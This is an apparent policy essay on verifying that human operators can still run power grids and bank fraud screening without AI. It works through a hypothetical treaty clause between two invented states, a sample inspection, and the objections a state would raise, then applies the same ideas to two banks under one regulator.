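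These plans include people mostly as witnesses or inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks. Three monitor chips, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also consider controls on staff, such as travel limits, but think they would be very hard to verify.

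The longest list is in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which describes 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, from search warrants to lie detectors. None of them tests what people can do without AI. The one test of ability is for AI models, because an unexplained improvement would suggest that someone had done banned research.

The omission makes sense because these plans mainly aim to control how companies and states develop AI. A secret training run is just as dangerous whether or not grid operators have kept their skills. Delegation limits concern how people use AI, which Harack and colleagues consider harder to regulate than development because it happens in so many places and involves more private information.

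A skill test resembles on-site inspection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as usable now, although it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

Interest in verification is growing. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and calls for more research and testing to find arrangements that both countries would accept. Governments have been less ambitious. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports on a proposal for the two countries to alert each other to such incidents,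 which wouldn't require either to admit inspectors.

### A draft clause

Imagine two rival states, Arland and Boria, that both use AI to run their power grids. Each worries that the other will automate everything and gain an advantage, and each would like its own people to be able to take over. They might agree on this:

1. In every control region, whichever crew is on shift must be able to run the grid without AI for eight hours, including after a major failure.
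2. The clause covers anyone who can switch a transmission line, change a power station's output or cut off customers. Job titles don't matter, and contractors count.
3. Each state keeps a register of these people, updates it monthly and gives it to a joint inspectorate.
4. An annex lists the tools that crews may use, with version numbers. Everything else is off.
5. Twice a year, the inspectorate draws one region in each state at random. It gives 48 hours' notice of the place, but no notice of the crews or the faults.
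6. Three examiners mark each test, one from each state and one from a neutral country. A common fund pays them.
7. The inspected state can contest a result within 12 hours. A neutral specialist then decides, using the recordings.
8. A crew that fails takes a second test within two days, on a different fault and with different examiners.
9. A crew that fails twice leaves the control room until it passes. If two or more crews in the region fail twice, the state is in breach.
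10. A state in breach may not add AI functions in that region and has six months to pass another inspection. If it fails again, the other state may suspend its own duties under the clause.

If a state is in breach, Article 10 freezes the AI's role while the state retrains its staff. Making the state switch off its AI would hand the grid to people who had just shown that they couldn't run it.

Article 5 makes inspections routine and uses a random draw, so that nobody has to strain diplomatic relations by making an accusation to get one. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

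The two states should also rehearse an inspection before any result counts. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain sponsored a practice inspection of nuclear warhead dismantlement, in which participants played the hosts and the inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily the two sides could lose confidence in the process.

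### One inspection from start to finish

On a Monday morning, the inspectorate draws the fifth of Arland's eight regions. Arland has until Wednesday to prepare the simulator and find relief crews to run the real grid. The region has two control rooms and 60 operators, who work in twelve crews of five.

The inspectors first compare the register with login and door records from the past three months. They find a contractor who worked nine night shifts and isn't on the register. Arland calls this a clerical error. The inspectors report it, add the contractor to the draw and check more shifts for other missing names.

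The inspectors then draw six names, and each person drawn brings the crew they last worked with. If two names come from the same crew, the inspectors draw again. If three of the twelve crews couldn't cope without AI, this draw would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. One operator in the chosen crews is ill, so the inspectors draw a relief operator to fill in, and the absent operator will take a test later.

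#### Proving that the AI is off

This is the hardest part technically, because inspectors have to establish that something is absent. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has a capability by using it, but needs far more evidence to prove that something doesn't exist.

Arland and Boria therefore prepared the simulator months earlier. Their technicians reviewed its software together, removed the AI functions, and each kept a hash of the result. On Wednesday they recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the software. The simulator runs on sealed computers with no outside connection, in a room that blocks radio signals.

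Both sides also chose computers too weak to run the AI that Arland uses in its live control rooms. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar idea for weapons, in which a state shows that a device lacks the computing power for full autonomy. A small AI model could still run on a weak computer, so the technicians feed the simulator a series of faults and check that the alarms appear in time order, with nothing highlighted.

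#### The test and a disputed result

Each test lasts a full eight-hour shift, and two crews take it each day. A crew begins by matching supply to rising demand. At a time the examiners have drawn by lot, a storm takes out two transmission lines and one meter starts to give false readings. Later, part of the region loses power. The crew has to meet the last of these standards and at least three of the other four:

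| Task | Standard |
|---|---|
| Relieve an overloaded line | Within 10 minutes |
| Bring supply and demand back into balance | Within 15 minutes |
| Find the false meter reading | Before it leads to a wrong order |
| Restore power after the blackout | 80% of affected customers within four hours |
| Protect repair workers | Never switch on a line they are working on |

Four crews pass. The fifth misses the false reading and takes 14 minutes to relieve the overloaded line, so the examiners fail it. Arland objects that the alarm appeared late. The neutral specialist checks the simulator's data, finds that the alarm reached the screen five minutes after the overload began, and reduces the crew's time to nine minutes. The crew has now missed only one standard, so it passes.

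The sixth crew switches on a line while simulated repair workers are still on it. Arland doesn't contest the result. Two days later the crew faces a different fault. It is slow to notice another overload and takes six hours to restore power. The crew has now failed twice and has to leave the control room until it passes.

One such crew doesn't put Arland in breach, but somebody has to cover its shifts, and a promise to retrain it doesn't help in the meantime. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) illustrates the problem. Suppose skill falls by 10% a month and new training takes four months to have any effect. A workforce then has to start about 37% above the minimum to stay above it until the training takes effect. Arland therefore needs spare crews, or a standard for its own staff well above the treaty's.

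In a short report, the inspectorate tells Boria that the register had one missing name, five of six crews passed, and Arland isn't in breach.

### What a pass shows about delegation

Boria now has good evidence that most of the region's crews can run the grid, but it would also like to know whether they actually do. One could reasonably argue that they must, because skill fades without use, and operators who still have it have presumably been using it.

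Gan and Gan cite evidence that practice matters. In one study of colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did.

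Their own model shows why a sensible manager might let skill decline. In it, an organisation decides how much practice to pay for while an automated checker looks for errors. With the weakest checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%, because human skill adds so little on a normal day that the organisation stops paying for practice. These results are from a model, not real workplaces. But if the mechanism is right, skill is unlikely to last beside a very good AI unless someone pays to maintain it, so passing a competence test is evidence that someone has.

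They may have paid for drills, however. AI could make every live decision in Arland's region, with the operators approving each one within a second, while every operator spends two days a month in a simulator practising on varied faults with the AI off. If they work 18 days a month, the drills take about 11% of their time. They could then pass the inspection without a leaked scenario, an impostor or a hidden earpiece.

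This is a strong counterexample because nobody has cheated on the test. Gan and Gan treat future skill as the current skill that is retained plus what practice and training add. A test measures the total and can't show how much came from each source. They also cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, so a crew trained through drills might even outperform one that learned on the job.

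Light drilling may not be enough. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), one AI-free day in five raised human capability from 0.159 to 0.305, still well below the model's resilience threshold of 0.5. Simulated workers are weak evidence about real ones, though, and a state that wanted to pass could drill more.

Some invented numbers show how little a pass does to separate real work from drilling. Suppose Boria starts out thinking that three situations are equally likely:

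| Situation in the control room | Chance of passing | Boria's estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| People make the decisions | 95% | 49% |
| AI makes the decisions, and staff drill | 90% | 46% |
| AI makes the decisions, and staff don't drill | 10% | 5% |

The pass nearly rules out neglect, but Boria is still almost as unsure as before about who runs the grid, because either kind of well-prepared crew would probably pass.

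A competence clause therefore suits a promise to keep delegation reversible better than a promise to keep it limited. Reversibility is valuable in itself. If disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost every realistic way to regain control, a workforce that regularly practices working without AI keeps one of those ways open, as long as someone still has the authority to switch the AI off.

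### Finding out who makes the live decisions

If the agreement also limits delegation, the inspectors need more than the test. One improvement is to test whichever crew is at the desk while a relief crew takes over. The simulator starts from a copy of the grid as it was minutes earlier. Before any simulated failure, the examiners ask the tested crew which lines are close to their limits and what it was planning to do next.

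People who have been making the decisions should be able to answer questions about the current situation. Gan and Gan distinguish losing track of the situation from losing a skill, so a well-drilled crew could do badly on these questions and well on the rest. But a crew that watches the screens closely could answer all of these questions without having made any of the decisions.

#### Comparing the test with the records

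Sealed decision records are more useful when inspectors know how often operators catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose the inspectors run an extra test with the AI on, and operators reject 80% of the bad recommendations planted in it. The inspectors then draw 2,000 records of live decisions, and engineers conclude that ten of the AI's recommendations were clearly wrong given the information available at the time. Operators who were checking as carefully as in the test should have rejected about eight of them. If they rejected none, they were almost certainly checking less carefully than in the test.

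Neither kind of evidence could establish this alone. But the comparison gets weaker as AI improves. If only one recommendation in 2,000 were wrong, even careful operators would have a 20% chance of missing it, so one wrong approval would be very weak evidence.

#### Requiring some shifts without AI

The agreement could also require people to do the real work part of the time. Gan and Gan explain that American reactor operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. An eleventh article could require every grid operator to work seven shifts a quarter with the AI off and a second crew ready to step in.

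If a rule required some shifts to run without AI, people would have to make the decisions on those shifts, and inspectors could visit during one to confirm it. The rule wouldn't cover the other shifts, and it would need good records. In 2016, government auditors found that American regulators had encouraged airline pilots to fly manually but couldn't tell how often pilots did so.

Operators know who makes the decisions, so inspectors should interview them too. But Harack and colleagues warn that a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or give sensitive jobs to loyal people. Interviews are therefore more likely to expose a careless company than a government determined to hide the truth.

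### Objections a state would raise

#### The tests would show an enemy where to attack

If a region fails its test, Boria learns that disabling Arland's AI there could cause a long blackout. Arland's best reply to its generals is that the weakness exists whether or not Boria knows about it, and that Arland can test its crews privately and fix the problem before inspectors come. The inspectorate can also delay its reports and leave out which region it visited.

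That reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because Boria's own examiner was in the room. Arland could ask for neutral examiners only, but Boria would then have to trust them. During a serious crisis, both states would probably suspend inspections when each most wanted to know how the other would cope.

#### The simulator would expose secret systems

A realistic simulator contains a map of the grid and its weak points. To keep that information secret, Arland could test crews on an invented network instead, with its own screens and procedures. Crews could not rely on local knowledge, so they would need a day to learn the map, and the pass mark would have to allow for that. Arland would also lose one of the better checks on delegation, because it could no longer start the test from a copy of the live grid.

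Cold War negotiators faced harder versions of this problem. Harack and colleagues describe nuclear inspection rules that limited where inspectors could go, let them weigh or measure an object without seeing it directly, and allowed hosts to cover sensitive parts. They also advise states to keep AI hardware away from military sites so that inspectors are less likely to see anything sensitive. States could apply the same advice to a simulator by putting it in an ordinary office building.

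#### Armed forces would be exempt

Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, rules on AI-enabled weapons would be verifiable only to a limited degree. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* reports that Britain and France have adopted versions of the American commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. However, no government is likely to let a rival's examiner into its nuclear command centre.

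Armies have their own reasons to test unaided skill, because an enemy may jam or destroy their AI. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) recommends that armies rotate operators through work without AI and report the measured results alongside the state of their equipment. This would make armies more resilient but wouldn't reassure a rival who can't see the results.

An agreement can at least keep the exemption narrow by listing the exempt sites. Without a list, Arland could exempt a civilian control room by posting a few soldiers there and calling it a military base.

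#### A failing state would leave

Arland might rather quit the agreement than retrain thousands of people. Small early penalties and six months to recover make staying easier. The agreement could also require a year's notice of withdrawal, with inspections continuing during that year.

Refusing an inspection should count against a state as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that other parties can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear non-proliferation. But suspicion won't keep a state in compliance if it expects to gain more from full automation than it would lose if the agreement ended. The clause works only while each side values the other's restraint more than its own freedom to automate.

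#### Unaided skill is worth little when AI is far better

This objection is the most likely to grow stronger with time, because as AI improves, a state pays more to maintain skills it hopes never to use. In Gan and Gan's model, requiring an organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker adds no cost when the checker is weak, because the organisation would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, the same requirement raises costs by about 15%.

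The grid crew has to keep hospitals supplied and restore power in hours instead of weeks, and people ran grids without AI for more than a century. The crew doesn't have to match the AI, which might run the system more cheaply and with fewer faults.

The reply fails for some other work. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), British financial authorities warned in May 2026 that the most advanced AI models are already better than skilled people at cyberattacks. A human team defending a bank's computers against such a model could be fully competent by any older standard and still lose. Testing whether the team can do the whole job without AI would therefore waste money. It would be better to test whether staff can disconnect the important systems, keep a basic service going and bring in a different defensive AI.

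### Two rival firms under one regulator

Suppose two competing banks use AI to stop fraudulent payments, and each suspects the other has dismissed the people who could do it by hand. A financial regulator can settle this much more easily than Arland and Boria can.

The regulator can enter either bank without its permission. It can demand staff lists and payment logs, use one definition of "unaided", send its own examiners, and fine a bank that refuses. A bank that fails can't withdraw from the law, though it could move some work abroad. The regulator could also keep an inspector on site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspector could see who makes the live decisions, which Boria has to infer.

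Whistleblowers are also more useful here. Scher notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee who knows that the manual team exists only on paper would have a strong reason to report it and much less to fear than an operator who reported on a government.

British law already requires part of what a competence clause would. Shelby explains that banks must identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption each can suffer, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. These rules cover services that depend on AI. Shelby calls a human fallback "fictional" if the bank has dismantled it or let it decay, much like the fake fallback in the 72-hour proposal.

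#### What the banks' test would look like

No human team could check millions of payments a day, so the definition of "unaided" would allow an older program with fixed rules, and people would review whatever it flags. The regulator draws 20 analysts from each bank's register, switches off the AI in a copy of the system, and gives them a day of invented payments that include known frauds. The analysts must stop most of the large frauds without holding up too many honest customers.

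The bank can make the task easier by temporarily accepting more false alarms. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the share of errors that staff catch from 21.5% to 50.6%. Customers would complain about payments delayed by false alarms, so the regulator should decide before the test how many delays are acceptable in an emergency.

Shelby gives the example of a bank that has dismantled its fixed-rule program and replaced it with AI. The bank may have skilled analysts and still fail, because they would be without the program to work with. It would have to restore the program as well as train people.

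#### What stays difficult

Trade secrets are still a problem. A bank's fraud rules are valuable to criminals and competitors, so staff from the rival bank can't serve as examiners, although they may know the work best. The regulator could hire retired analysts and bind them to secrecy. It should then publish only whether each bank passed, so the rival would have to trust the regulator's judgement.

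Testing is a greater burden for small banks than for large ones. A large bank can spare 20 analysts for a day and run its own simulator, while a small one might have only 20 analysts in all. Several small banks could share a simulator, and the regulator could test a few of their people at a time. If the regulator exempted small banks, a large bank might move its payment checks to a small subsidiary to avoid the test.

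Testing one bank at a time can also miss a shared weakness. Shelby warns that many firms depend on the same few AI providers, so one failure could hit all of them at once. Two banks might each pass because each plans to hire 200 temporary analysts from the same agency, which has only 250. The regulator can find this by comparing the two plans or testing both banks on the same day.
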